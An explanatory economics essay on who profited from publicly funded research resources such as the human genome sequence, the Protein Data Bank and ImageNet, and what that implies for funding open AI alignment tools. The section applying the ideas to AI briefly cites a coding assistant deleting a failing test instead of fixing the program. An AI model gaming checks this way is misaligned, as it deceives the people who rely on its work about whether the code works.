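# Who captured the returns from publicly funded scientific infrastructure, and what this means for funding open AI alignment infrastructure

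## What counts as scientific infrastructure, a return and capture

Scientific infrastructure means data, software, standards or facilities built for many researchers to use, rather than to answer one question. Governments pay for much of it, and companies often build products on it. Economists have debated since the late 1950s who should pay for such work and who benefits from it. The same debate now arises over free tools and data for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers and users intend. The human genome sequence, the Protein Data Bank and ImageNet are three older resources that make useful comparisons.

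The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and produced the first sequence of human DNA, about 92% complete. The US Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded the American researchers, according to *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from the NIH's genome institute, NHGRI. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, became a major partner early on, according to the US Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Information*. Drug and biotechnology companies used the sequence, and so did Celera, a private company competing to sequence the genome. The commonly cited cost of $3 billion was the projected funding for 13 years of many kinds of genomics, including work on yeast, mice and new sequencing technology, according to the US Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget*. Human sequencing took only a small fraction of this, so any estimate of the return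 per dollar depends heavily on which spending is counted.

The Protein Data Bank is an archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which laboratories work out by experiment and deposit there. It opened in 1971 with seven structures and now holds more than 240,000. The National Science Foundation, the NIH and the Department of Energy fund its American operations, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank*, an article on the US data centre. Rutgers University's *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed* puts one round of federal support at $49.4 million. By 1996, the archive's uses included industrial biotechnology research, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF Funds International Protein Data Bank*. Google DeepMind later trained AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, on the archive.

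ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Kai Li of Princeton began building in 2008. It held 3.2 million images when Deng (2009) introduced it and 14,197,122 by October 2013, according to History of Information's *ImageNet, an Image Database and Ontology* (2013). Google, Microsoft and other technology companies used it to train and compare image-recognition systems. ImageNet was only partly publicly funded, because technology companies supplied some of the research money. It is also only partly open. The access terms reproduced on the *ImageNet* page of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, allow only non-commercial research and education.

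### Why firms build too little of it

The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of American government support for computing research, defines a pure public good by two properties: one person's use does not use it up, and keeping other people out is costly. A protein structure on an open website has both. A telescope or a computing cluster lacks the first, because other groups can't use the hours that one group takes, so a facility can be scientific infrastructure without being a public good. Whether outsiders have access is partly a decision. If the protein files were put behind a password, they would become a club good, which members can share without using it up but outsiders cannot reach. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) gives academic journals as an example of a club good.

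Technical standards are an unusual case because they gain value as more people adopt them. The National Research Council's examples include the thread sizes of nuts and bolts. Every manufacturer benefits from a common size, but it may not be worthwhile for any one of them to design it and give it away. Shared benchmarks work in much the same way, since a score on ImageNet is informative because other groups report scores on the same images.

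Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962 gave the standard account of why private firms undersupply research. Nelson's starting point was that basic research throws up uses in many fields, and few firms operate in all of them. He therefore expected companies with many product lines to do more of it, as Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, summarise the argument. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, adds three more general reasons:

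- Research is risky, and insuring a firm against failure would weaken its incentive to succeed.
- The firm can keep only part of the value. Copying information costs little, so one buyer can undercut the seller, and putting the information to productive use tends to reveal it.
- A firm needs a given piece of information only once, however much it produces with it, so the benefit grows with use while the cost of discovery stays fixed.

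Information is hard to sell because buyers cannot judge its value without seeing it, and once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay.

Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research, whose output feeds other research. Suppose elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. Everyone who later uses the metal for that property owes something to the tests. So does an inventor who tries chemically related metals because of the result, and anyone who benefits from what that inventor finds. A patent system that traced all these debts would be, in Arrow's words, "unimaginably complex and subtle".

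Arrow also held that information, once it exists, should be free apart from the cost of sending it, since any price will put off someone who could have used it. This matters for complaints about capture because it implies that a funder should want companies to use a public dataset without paying. But a price of zero gives nobody a commercial reason to make the dataset, so Arrow wanted government, or some other body not governed by profit and loss, to pay for research.

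In economics, the private return is the part of the benefit that one firm or person keeps, and the social return is the benefit to everyone, set against the cost. A spillover is a benefit or harm to people who neither paid for the work nor did it. *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 1998) points out that when other firms free-ride on a discovery, the social return rises but the private return does not. Appropriability is the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can keep.

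Winter (2006), in *The Logic of Appropriability*, ties these together in a simple condition. Let V be the total benefit of an invention, S the share the inventor expects to keep and C the cost. The inventor goes ahead if

S × V > C

whereas society comes out ahead if V > C. Take a dataset that costs $5 million and yields $60 million of benefit. It is well worth building, but a firm that could keep only a twentieth of the benefit would get $3 million back and would leave it alone. Winter draws a less familiar conclusion from the same condition. Where V is very large and C is small, inventions happen even when S is tiny, and the small share then affects the inventor's wealth but not the pace of progress. Chasing a bigger share can even do damage, if it leads the inventor to choose a strategy with a smaller V.

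The Cato Institute's *End Government Science Funding* argues against public funding on the grounds that it displaces private funding. It cites a study by the economist Edwin Mansfield of 16 major American oil and chemical companies, all of which invested in pure science between 1960 and 1970. But the National Research Council's claim is that firms do too little basic research, and Mansfield's finding that all 16 did some doesn't show whether they did enough. Public and private research also don't always compete. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Science Funding Contrarian* notes that for-profit firms carry out virtually all modern drug development and rely greatly on publicly funded knowledge to do it.

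*Should the Government Fund Scientific Research?*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, raises a better objection, that a public good need not be undersupplied if one party gains enough from it to cover the cost. The logic is right, and the genome may be an example. Infoplease's *Human Genome Project* reports that the private sequencing venture began in 1998 and aimed to finish in three years, so somebody evidently expected to profit from sequencing. The general theory of public goods therefore cannot show that a particular resource needed public money, because that depends on what firms would have built without it.

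Firms can also spend too much. The National Research Council describes races in which launching a product six months before a rival may be worth a great deal to the firm but little to its customers. The private return is then high relative to the social return, the reverse of the usual problem.

In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still holds that patents on basic findings are bad for progress, but admits he wrongly assumed in 1959 that the law did not allow them. If a finding can be patented, people have to choose to keep it open and then defend its openness.

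### Who profits when the resource is free

Public funding gets a resource built but does not determine who makes money from it afterwards. *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (Teece, 1986) argues that when imitation is easy, the profits from an innovation may go to the owners of certain complementary assets rather than to its developers. Here, a complementary asset is something scarce, such as computing power, laboratories or customers, that a firm needs to profit from a free resource.

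The main example in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of Teece's paper, is the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from x-rays. The British firm EMI developed it and brought it to the United States in 1973. The scanner was so sophisticated that hospitals needed a great deal of training and servicing, which EMI was not set up to provide. General Electric and another company, Technicare, could provide both. They already sold medical equipment, had a reputation for reliable service, and could take the scanner apart and copy its essential features. By 1978 EMI had lost its market lead to Technicare, which General Electric soon overtook. In October 1979 EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention. That same year, the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue.

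EMI tried to keep its invention to itself and failed. The provider of an open dataset lets anyone copy it, so imitation is as easy as it can be and complementary assets matter even more. In a hypothetical case, two firms download the same free dataset of protein structures. One owns laboratories where it can test drug candidates it finds in the data, and the dataset adds $10 million to its profits. The other has no laboratories and gains nothing from the dataset.

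The outcome in this example depends on how scarce laboratories are. If plenty were available to rent at a competitive price, the second firm could rent one and enter the market, and competition would pass much of the $10 million on to patients as lower prices. If the first firm owned the only suitable laboratories, it could charge its rival for access and collect most of the money either way. Teece thought that a complete monopoly over such assets was rare, so an owner who takes all the profit is the limiting case. Usually the parties bargain over the profit, and the owner of the scarce asset gets a good share.

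A firm with laboratories also needs staff who can read a protein structure. Cohen and Levinthal use the term "absorptive capacity" for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, and that a firm which neglects a field early on may be shut out of it later. In Nelson and Arrow's account, it is puzzling that some companies pay for basic research whose results mostly become public. Absorptive capacity explains why they do, because the research keeps their staff able to use other people's findings.

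Cohen and Levinthal tested the idea on data on American companies' research spending. In chemicals and electrical equipment, spending was higher where knowledge leaked more easily between firms. If leaks only discouraged research, it would have been lower. The result was not quite significant under one of their statistical methods, and they did not regard it as a direct test of their model. Still, it suggests that free knowledge can attract private spending, at least from firms already equipped to use it.

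### Four questions inside one

Capturing value means keeping part of what a resource makes possible, as profit, company value, prestige or strategic position. Different parties can capture different forms of value. For example, EMI's engineer won a Nobel Prize for the CT scanner, but General Electric won the market for it. "Who captured the returns?" also combines four questions that need different evidence.

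- Who used the resource? Download records and citations can answer this. In the invented example both firms are users, although one of them made nothing.
- Who earned money from it? This takes company accounts, sale prices or licence fees. Here the answer is the firm with laboratories.
- Who was better off in the end? Patients belong in this answer, and profit figures leave them out. If they value a new drug at $50 million more than they pay for it, they have gained five times as much as the firm.
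- Who would have had the same thing anyway? This is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the investment. Suppose the firm with laboratories could have built the dataset itself for $4 million. It would have done so and kept $6 million, so the free release was worth $4 million to it, not $10 million.

Published claims about the three resources tend to answer one of these questions and leave the reader to infer the rest. RCSB PDB's *Enabling Breakthroughs in Scientific and Biomedical Research and Education*, a leaflet from the protein archive's US data centre, reports that the archive has contributed data to more than a million research papers. This is strong evidence that the archive is used, but it gives no information about earnings. NHGRI writes that the economic benefits of genomics have greatly offset the Human Genome Project's cost. That may well be true, but the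 claim does not subtract what the private venture would have produced. RCSB PDB's *Commemorating 75 Years of Discovery and Innovation at the NSF* makes a counterfactual claim, that fifty years of open access accelerated AI tools for predicting protein structure. This is plausible, since such tools learn from known structures, but it comes from the archive's own operators and does not estimate how much time was saved.

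### The terms applied to AI

Alignment work includes training a coding assistant to repair a faulty program rather than delete the test that exposes the fault. A capability developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, whose main business is building more capable AI models. Open alignment infrastructure is freely available tools, data and tests meant for alignment research, such as Inspect, a toolkit from the UK's AI Security Institute for testing how models behave.

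The case for funding such things closely resembles Arrow's. Blomquist and colleagues, writing about AI safety more broadly, argue that markets may underprovide it because a company bears the cost of safety measures itself but cannot capture all the benefit. They also point out that some safety measures may advance AI capabilities, a complication that is much less prominent with protein structures. A drug company that uses the Protein Data Bank to make a drug is doing roughly what the archive's funders hoped for. A capability developer that uses a free alignment tool might get a safer model, a more powerful one sooner, or both. Acceleration, the time by which a piece of work brings forward more capable AI, counts as a harmful spillover for a funder who thinks AI is already moving too fast.

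## How returns divide between firms and users

In the invented drug example, the firm with laboratories kept $10 million and patients gained $50 million. Economists have tried to measure the same split in real markets. One estimate covers all American business in the second half of the twentieth century. Another covers AI chatbots, which are relevant because the companies that sell them are also likely to use open alignment tools.

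### Nordhaus's estimate for the American economy

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus asked whether new technology mostly raises producers' profits or lowers customers' prices. He estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004). The estimate counts only profit above the normal return on investment and risk-taking, so a firm that covered its costs and paid its investors an ordinary return could still appear to have kept almost nothing.

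The model starts with the share of the benefit that an innovator keeps in the first year, which Nordhaus put at about 7%. Suppose a new process cuts the cost of making a part from $10 to $9. The innovator charges about $9.07, keeping 7 cents while the buyer saves 93. The innovator's share then shrinks as patents expire, rivals copy the process or find a way around it, and better products appear. Nordhaus used an erosion rate of 20% a year, which leaves the innovator 5.6 cents in the second year and less than a cent after ten years, when buyers save nearly the whole dollar.

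The lifetime share compares the value today of the innovator's profits with the value today of all the benefits. Let *a* be the first-year share, *d* the yearly rate of erosion and *r* the rate at which future money is discounted. A benefit of B a year that lasts indefinitely is worth B/r today. The innovator's profits start at aB and shrink at the rate d, so they are worth aB/(r + d). Dividing the second by the first gives

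lifetime share = a × r / (r + d)

A discount rate of about 9% reproduces Nordhaus's figure, since 7% × 0.09/0.29 is 2.2%. If the innovation saves $100 million a year, the total savings are worth about $1.1 billion today, and the innovator's share is worth about $24 million. A discount rate of 5% would lower the share to 1.4%, because it gives more weight to distant years in which the innovator earns almost nothing. At the 9% rate, halving the speed of imitation would raise the share to only 3.3%. Even an innovator whom nobody copied would keep only 7%, so the low first-year share matters more than the erosion.

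Company accounts don't separate profits due to innovation from other profits, so Nordhaus inferred them from profits and productivity across the economy. In the model, each year's productivity growth adds new profits while imitation wears away the old ones. The two balance when innovators' profits reach a × g/d as a share of sales, where *g* is the yearly productivity growth that comes from innovation. NBER works an example with growth of 2%, a first-year share of 50% and erosion of 10%, which should give profits of 10% of sales. (The summary prints 2%, apparently a slip, because it goes on to say that these profits would be half the return to capital, and that return is 20% of sales in the example.)

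Profits of that size would add 5 percentage points a year to the return on capital. But American nonfinancial corporations earned only 5.9% after tax over the 40 years before the study, which was close to their cost of capital. Little of that return could therefore have been profit from innovation, and Nordhaus attributed only about 0.2 percentage points of it to such profit.

Nordhaus also applied the model to the dot-com boom. If productivity growth in computing, software and telecommunications had jumped from 5% to 15% a year after 1995, and firms could keep 90% of the extra benefit, their value would have risen by $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. With his estimates of how much firms keep and how quickly that share erodes, the increase would have been only $400 billion. He speculated that investors had overestimated how much of the benefit firms could keep.

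The 2.2% is an average over very different industries. NBER contrasts weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and gains pass to customers, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents may let producers keep a large fraction. The average also includes productivity growth from knowledge that no company owned, which lowers it. The figure is a good reason to doubt that innovators usually keep most of what they create, but it is weak evidence about any one industry, especially one where a few firms own the scarce complementary assets.

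### What chatbots are worth to their users

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates the consumer surplus from AI chatbots in the United States, which is what people gain from them beyond what they pay. The often-quoted $796 billion for the human genome refers to economic output, not consumer surplus.

The researchers asked chatbot users whether they would give up all such tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers compared how many people accepted at each sum and fitted a curve showing the share who would keep their access as the offer rose. The median valuation is the sum at which half would accept, and the mean is the area under the curve up to $500. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* points out that subscribers who give up the tools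 also stop paying for them, so the answers already take the price into account.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean valuation per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The last row is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by 12 months. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that a further survey in July 2026 put the surplus at $183 billion, 58% more than a year earlier. The average valuation had fallen slightly since March, so the growth since then came from new users.

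In March 2026 the mean valuation was about eleven times the median. Much of the difference comes from people who turned down the top offer of $500, as 12% of those who received it did. Counted at $500 each, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 mean, or nearly half. If every user had the median valuation, the yearly surplus would be about $16 billion. The mean is the right figure for calculating a total, but this one depends heavily on a small group of enthusiasts answering a hypothetical question. Nobody lost access or received any money, so people could refuse $500 without giving anything up, which may inflate the mean. Capping valuations at $500 may lower it, because some of these people might have held out for much more.

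The sample may also contain too many heavy users, which would inflate the total because frequency of use was the strongest predictor of valuation in the survey. About a quarter of the users surveyed in March had a paid subscription, sometimes through work. Since 56% of adults used the tools, about 14% of all adults would have had one. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) examined credit and debit card records for 174 million consumers and found that only 2.9% were paying any of four major AI providers in April 2026. Employers' subscriptions and smaller providers account for some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

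The skew is relevant to a dispute between two economics writers in autumn 2026. Paul Krugman argued that hardly any of AI's benefits reach ordinary Americans. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, replied that Krugman had basically ignored the gains to consumers, among other benefits. The survey partly supports both writers, because the total gain to consumers is large, but half of users would give up every chatbot for a month for about $11.

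### How much the companies take

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the surplus with the $14.2 billion that the research firm Gartner forecast consumers worldwide would spend on these tools in 2025. American users alone gained about $8 for every dollar of that spending. An earlier comparison by two of the researchers, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), found an even higher ratio, with $97 billion of surplus in 2024 against $7 billion of American revenue.

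These revenue figures are now badly out of date. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, extrapolated to a full year, rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion by October (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of that month, according to a company filing described in *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

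Much of this money comes from businesses, and the survey does not measure what businesses gain. Egan and colleagues put the consumer share of revenue at about 60% for OpenAI at the start of 2026 and about 20% for Anthropic. If those shares still held in October, consumers worldwide were paying the two companies roughly $46 billion a year. The $183 billion surplus from July amounts to about $4 of benefit to American users per dollar of that revenue, half the 2025 ratio. This is a rough calculation, and the ratio for the United States alone must be higher, because the revenue figure includes consumers in other countries while the surplus covers only American users. Still, users' benefit seems to be shrinking relative to the companies' revenue.

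Revenue also overstates what the companies keep. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, so much of its customers' money will go to suppliers. The chatbot ratios can't be compared directly with Nordhaus's 2.2%, because he estimated above-normal profit over the life of an innovation, while the chatbot study uses one year's sales. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their result consistent with his, and the direction is the same.

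Whether users keep their large share depends on competition. Egan and colleagues found that only 20% to 45% of paying customers stay with a major provider for a year, and that switching rises around new model releases. They infer from a demand model that customers care about price and see the services as increasingly close substitutes. They expect consumers to keep a large share of the surplus unless one provider pulls well ahead in quality. That prediction seems right for household subscriptions, but their card data exclude business customers, who supply most of Anthropic's revenue.

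Some evidence points the other way. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) finds that sales are more concentrated where AI innovation is more concentrated, and that AI patenting goes together with faster growth in markups, the margin of price over cost. These correlations don't establish that AI caused the higher markups. Advertising gives companies a more direct way to capture returns, because it lets them earn money from people who pay nothing. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) notes that OpenAI's advertising business had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue by the end of August 2026. In the paper's theoretical model of a monopoly chatbot provider, advertising can fund useful service for people who would otherwise get none. It can also leave subscribers worse off, because the company makes its middle plans less attractive, which lets it charge more for an unchanged plan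 without advertising.

### A share of profit and a share of benefit

Neither estimate subtracts harm to outsiders. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention addiction and the loss of expertise as possible harms they did not count, and any added risk from more capable AI would be another. Subtracting these harms could shrink the total benefit, or even make it negative, without changing any company's profit.

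Complaints that firms captured the returns usually concern their profits, such as General Electric's from the CT scanner. Profits show how the sellers divided the money, but the gain to hospitals and patients depends mainly on the scanner's price.

A firm can take all of the profit from a product built on a free dataset and still receive only a small share of the net benefit. In a hypothetical case, users value such a product at $100 million a year. Five firms could each supply the whole market, four at a cost of $40 million a year and the fifth, which has cheaper computing power, at $34 million. The fifth firm cannot charge much more than $40 million in total, because one of the others would undercut it. It therefore earns about $6 million a year and its rivals earn nothing, while users are about $60 million better off. The firm's profit is about one-eleventh of the $66 million net benefit.

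If the four rivals close and nobody can replace them, the remaining firm can raise its price towards $100 million and take most of the users' $60 million as well. Its share of the profit is still 100%.

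## How open release of the human genome moved profit downstream

A funder can create competition by giving away something that a company is trying to sell. This happened around 2001, when the Human Genome Project and its private competitor, Celera, were both sequencing the human genome. The public project put its data online for anyone to use, while Celera charged drug companies millions of dollars a year for access.

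### Free data and a two-year head start

In February 1996, about 50 scientists, administrators and funders met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the human genome and agree how to share the results. American policy gave laboratories six months to release their data. John Sulston and Robert Waterston proposed daily release. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces this practice to their work on the DNA of a nematode worm.

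The resulting Bermuda Principles covered human sequence from all large centres with public or charitable funding. According to the summary in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence*, these centres were asked to release raw sequence as soon as possible and to send finished sequence to public databases immediately. One aim was to keep the centres from gaining a "privileged position" in exploiting the data. Later accounts often describe a 24-hour rule, but in practice only some centres released data daily, and in 1997 others still released it as rarely as once a quarter. Some scientists objected to the whole idea. Maynard Olson, a yeast geneticist who boycotted the meeting, said that laboratories needed more than a day to check that their machines were working properly.

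Daily release also made genes harder to patent. An invention must be new to qualify for a patent, so publishing a raw sequence helps stop anyone from patenting it later. The NIH could not simply forbid such patents, because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and small businesses patent inventions from federally funded research. The people in Bermuda did not oppose patents in general, and one of them argued that a free raw sequence would "encourage creative and patentable activity by later parties". On this view, companies should make their money from tests and drugs based on the sequence, and nobody should make money from the sequence itself.

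Celera formed in May 1998, planning to finish sequencing the human genome several years before the public project. By the end of 1999, investors valued it at more than $2 billion (Eisenberg and Nelson, 2002, *Public vs. Proprietary Science*). Celera and the public project both published drafts in February 2001. Anyone could view Celera's draft on its website, and academics could use it free for non-commercial research. But users could not pass the data on, and anyone who wanted to develop a product from it had to negotiate a licence.

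These restrictions allowed Celera to sell subscriptions. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year, and universities and nonprofit institutes between $7,500 and $15,000 per laboratory. Subscribers were in effect buying a head start of up to two years, since they knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003. Celera's head, Craig Venter, said of Amgen, Novartis and another drug company, "They didn't want to wait for it."

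Celera also benefited from the public project it was competing with. It could download everything in GenBank, the free American database of DNA sequences, and add it to the database it sold. Eisenberg and Nelson reasoned that Celera's database should therefore be at least as good as the public one. But the public data limited what Celera could charge, since customers would pay only for what GenBank lacked.

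### What Celera's restrictions cost

Celera's terms let the economist Heidi Williams measure how restricting scientific data affects later research. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) compares 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced by 2001 with 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced that year. Celera's contracts bound only people who got the data from Celera. Once the public project had sequenced a gene, anyone could get it from GenBank without signing anything. The public project had sequenced every Celera gene by 2003, so any difference that remained in 2009 would be a lasting effect of a short restriction.

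Williams counted the papers that linked each gene to a trait or disease. She also recorded whether scientists had found such a link, how certain it was, and whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on the gene.

| | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 | Gap after adjusting for earlier papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 0.33 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40.1% | 56.3% | 15.8 points |
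| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 1.7 points |
| Used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% | 1.4 points |

The simple comparison overstates the harm. The public project had targeted genes of known medical importance first, such as the one for Huntington's disease, so the genes left to Celera were less promising on average. Williams adjusted for this by using the number of papers about each gene before 2001 as a measure of how promising it looked. The adjustment barely changes the gap in tentative links but cuts the gap in papers by more than half.

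Williams puts the overall shortfall at 20 to 30%. This is a fair summary of the adjusted gaps in the table, which range from 15% for papers to 35% for tentative links, measured against the average for all genes. She also estimates that the restrictions reduced output by about 1,400 papers and 40 diagnostic tests, but she bases those totals on the unadjusted gaps. Multiplying the adjusted gaps by 1,682 genes gives about 550 papers and 24 tests, which are probably better estimates.

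Earlier papers are an imperfect guide to a gene's promise, so Williams also followed the same genes over time. When a gene left Celera's control, the number of papers published about it each year rose by about 0.11, compared with an average of 0.24 papers per gene per year. The increase came in the first year of free access and then held steady. If researchers had merely been waiting for the restrictions to end, the number of papers should have jumped and then declined.

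Another of her comparisons uses only Celera genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and the number of earlier papers did not predict which genes came first. In 2008, the genes freed in 2003 were still less likely to have a known link than those freed in 2002, and the lag was consistent with losing one year of research and never making it up. The difference is statistically significant only in some years. Still, this comparison is the hardest to attribute to other causes, because all of the genes started under the same restrictions.

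Williams suggests several reasons why companies with ideas for profitable tests failed to agree on licences with Celera, even though both sides stood to gain. Celera did not know what a test would cost to develop, so the two sides could disagree about a fair price. The company would also have to describe its idea to Celera, which developed its own products and might copy it. Celera's customers therefore faced Arrow's problem of selling information. Academics could use the data for free, but even they were unsure of the terms. One scientist told Williams that she did not know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

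The study has two main limits. Some researchers may have switched from Celera genes to others, which would make the total loss smaller. Williams also takes Celera's existence as given. After Celera appeared, the public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credit Celera with the change. Getting the whole genome two years earlier might well be worth more than free access to 6% of the genes for two years, so Williams's results don't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. They do suggest that a government could have gained by paying Celera a lump sum to put its genes in the public domain, which would have rewarded the company without restricting anyone's use of them.

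### Why gene patents seem to have mattered less

Williams later reached a different result for gene patents in work with Bhaven Sampat. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019) matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and commercial investment, and found that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on either.

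Patented genes looked more valuable than other genes before anyone patented them, whereas Celera's genes looked less valuable. A simple comparison would therefore understate any harm from patents and exaggerate the harm from Celera's contracts. Both papers use methods meant to remove these biases, so their results probably differ for some other reason.

The likeliest explanation is that Celera restricted access to the data, while a patent restricts only its use. A patent has to describe the invention in enough detail for others to reproduce it, and the patent office publishes that description. A biologist can read about a patented gene, download its sequence from GenBank and start work without asking anyone. To use Celera's data, the same biologist had to accept a contract. Patent owners may also leave academics alone. A 1998 US patent on gene fragments caused little controversy, and Maxson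 Jones and colleagues cite the view that this was because nobody enforced it against researchers.

Even if the average effect is near zero, there can be serious harm in particular cases. Myriad Genetics held a US patent on testing for mutations in the BRCA genes, which raise the risk of breast cancer, and chose to be the only provider of the test. Cancer genetics laboratories were told in 1997 to stop offering it, according to the National Research Council's *Reaping the Benefits of Genomic and Proteomic Research* (2006). Patients who tested positive then found it difficult or impossible to get a second laboratory to check the result. A count of later inventions would miss much of this harm, because the test already existed but only one company sold it.

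The US Supreme Court has since ruled that DNA molecules with sequences found in nature cannot be patented, as *After Myriad*, an article on genetic testing, explains. However, *Sorry you asked?*, a review of the legal battles over such patents, describes a study that found exclusivity correlated with a licence earning revenue sooner. This is indirect evidence that exclusive rights may sometimes bring a test to patients sooner.

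### Why drug companies paid for public data

Other companies sold genetic data before Celera. In the early 1990s, firms such as Human Genome Sciences and Incyte began sequencing fragments of active genes, the small part of the genome that cells use to make proteins. They built private databases and applied for patents. Drug companies paid from less than $10 million to more than $100 million for access. Academic institutions were reluctant to sign access agreements because they would have had to share future patent rights with the database owners. By 2001, two biotechnology companies alone had filed more than 25,000 DNA-based patent applications, according to the National Research Council.

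Merck, a large drug company, responded in 1994 by paying for a free alternative. Through the Merck Gene Index, it funded Waterston's laboratory at Washington University in St Louis to sequence gene fragments and put the sequences in GenBank within 48 hours. By August 1995, the laboratory had released about 163,000 sequences. Merck's competitors had the same access to the data as Merck did.

Alan Williamson, a vice president of research at Merck, had feared that broad patents on poorly understood genes would hold up drug development. A company working on many genes might need permission from many owners. Human Genome Sciences had also given SmithKline Beecham, another drug company, exclusive rights for some uses of its data. Putting the sequences in GenBank made broad patents on them harder to obtain.

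The SNP Consortium, which began in 1999, applied the same reasoning to SNPs, the single-letter differences in DNA between people that researchers use to look for links between genes and disease. Private firms had started collecting SNPs, and the consortium's members wanted to publish them before anyone could patent them. Ten drug companies and the Wellcome Trust paid for the work. The NIH had also been funding public SNP data, but the Bayh-Dole Act restricted its power to stop grantees from patenting what they found. Eisenberg and Nelson remark that adding to the public domain seemed simpler for private firms than for the federal government.

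An example with invented figures shows why this can pay. Suppose ten drug companies each expect to spend $50 million over five years on access to a private database, and could produce the same data themselves for $60 million in total. If they split the cost, each spends $6 million and saves $50 million in fees. Letting competitors use the data doesn't reduce that saving, because none of the companies planned to sell it. A company acting alone would spend $60 million to save $50 million, so it would go ahead only if it expected some further benefit, such as avoiding the patent disputes that worried Merck.

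The drug companies had what Teece calls complementary assets: chemists, money for clinical trials and patents on finished drugs, so cheaper genetic data left their main source of profit intact. Database companies had no such protection because their product was the data. Free release therefore shifted profit from companies that sold genetic information to companies that sold products made with it.

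These projects support the objection that a public good can get enough funding if someone gains enough from it. But the companies paid for the most commercially promising parts of the genome. Active genes make up roughly 3% of it, and in the late 1990s most people assumed that much of the rest was "junk" of more interest to scientists than to investors. Celera attempted the whole genome but stopped in 2001 with an incomplete draft, and the public project finished the sequence. Public money was probably most important for the parts that nobody could expect to sell.

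### Who gained

Free data posed the least threat to companies that sold equipment. Private firms had developed automated sequencing machines by the late 1980s, before the public project began, and companies sold patented research tools to both academic and commercial laboratories. Their revenue did not depend on whether the public project or Celera finished first. Free sequence data may even have raised demand for their machines, because a reference genome makes sequencing a patient's DNA more useful.

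Companies that sold the data lost their market more gradually. Eisenberg and Nelson saw no sign in 2002 that GenBank had destroyed the business, and Celera was still signing up universities and hospitals. But by 2003, every gene in Celera's data was also in the public data. Celera eventually moved downstream too, becoming a healthcare company that developed and made gene-based products.

The most visible gain for drug companies was access without a subscription, which at Celera's prices saved a company that no longer needed one $5 million to $15 million a year. That is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to bring a drug to market, according to the National Research Council. Drug companies may have gained more from not having to negotiate with Celera over each product developed from its data. How much of these gains reached patients depended on drug prices, which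 patents on the finished drugs let companies keep high for years.

The effect of competition on patients is clearer in diagnostics. The public project sequenced the gene RAX2 in 2001, and Celera never controlled it. A 2004 paper linked the gene to age-related macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. By 2009, both the for-profit company Quest Diagnostics and several academic medical centres offered a test for it. A patient who doubted one laboratory's result could go to another, and no laboratory could charge much more than the rest. Myriad's BRCA test also depended on knowing a gene's sequence, but only Myriad had the right to sell it, so its patients had neither advantage.

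Academic researchers gained data they could use immediately and without a contract. Thomas Caskey, who announced the Merck Gene Index, recalled that almost every cell biologist he knew started the morning by looking at the latest entries. Some of this gain came from the scientists who did the sequencing, because they gave up the chance to study the data before anyone else.

These studies are much better evidence of where profits moved than of how large they were, and they do not put a value on each group's share. Williams counts papers and tests rather than dollars, and counts a test that saves lives the same as one that hardly anyone orders. Eisenberg and Nelson give the prices of database subscriptions, which reveal little about profits.

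### The $796 billion claim

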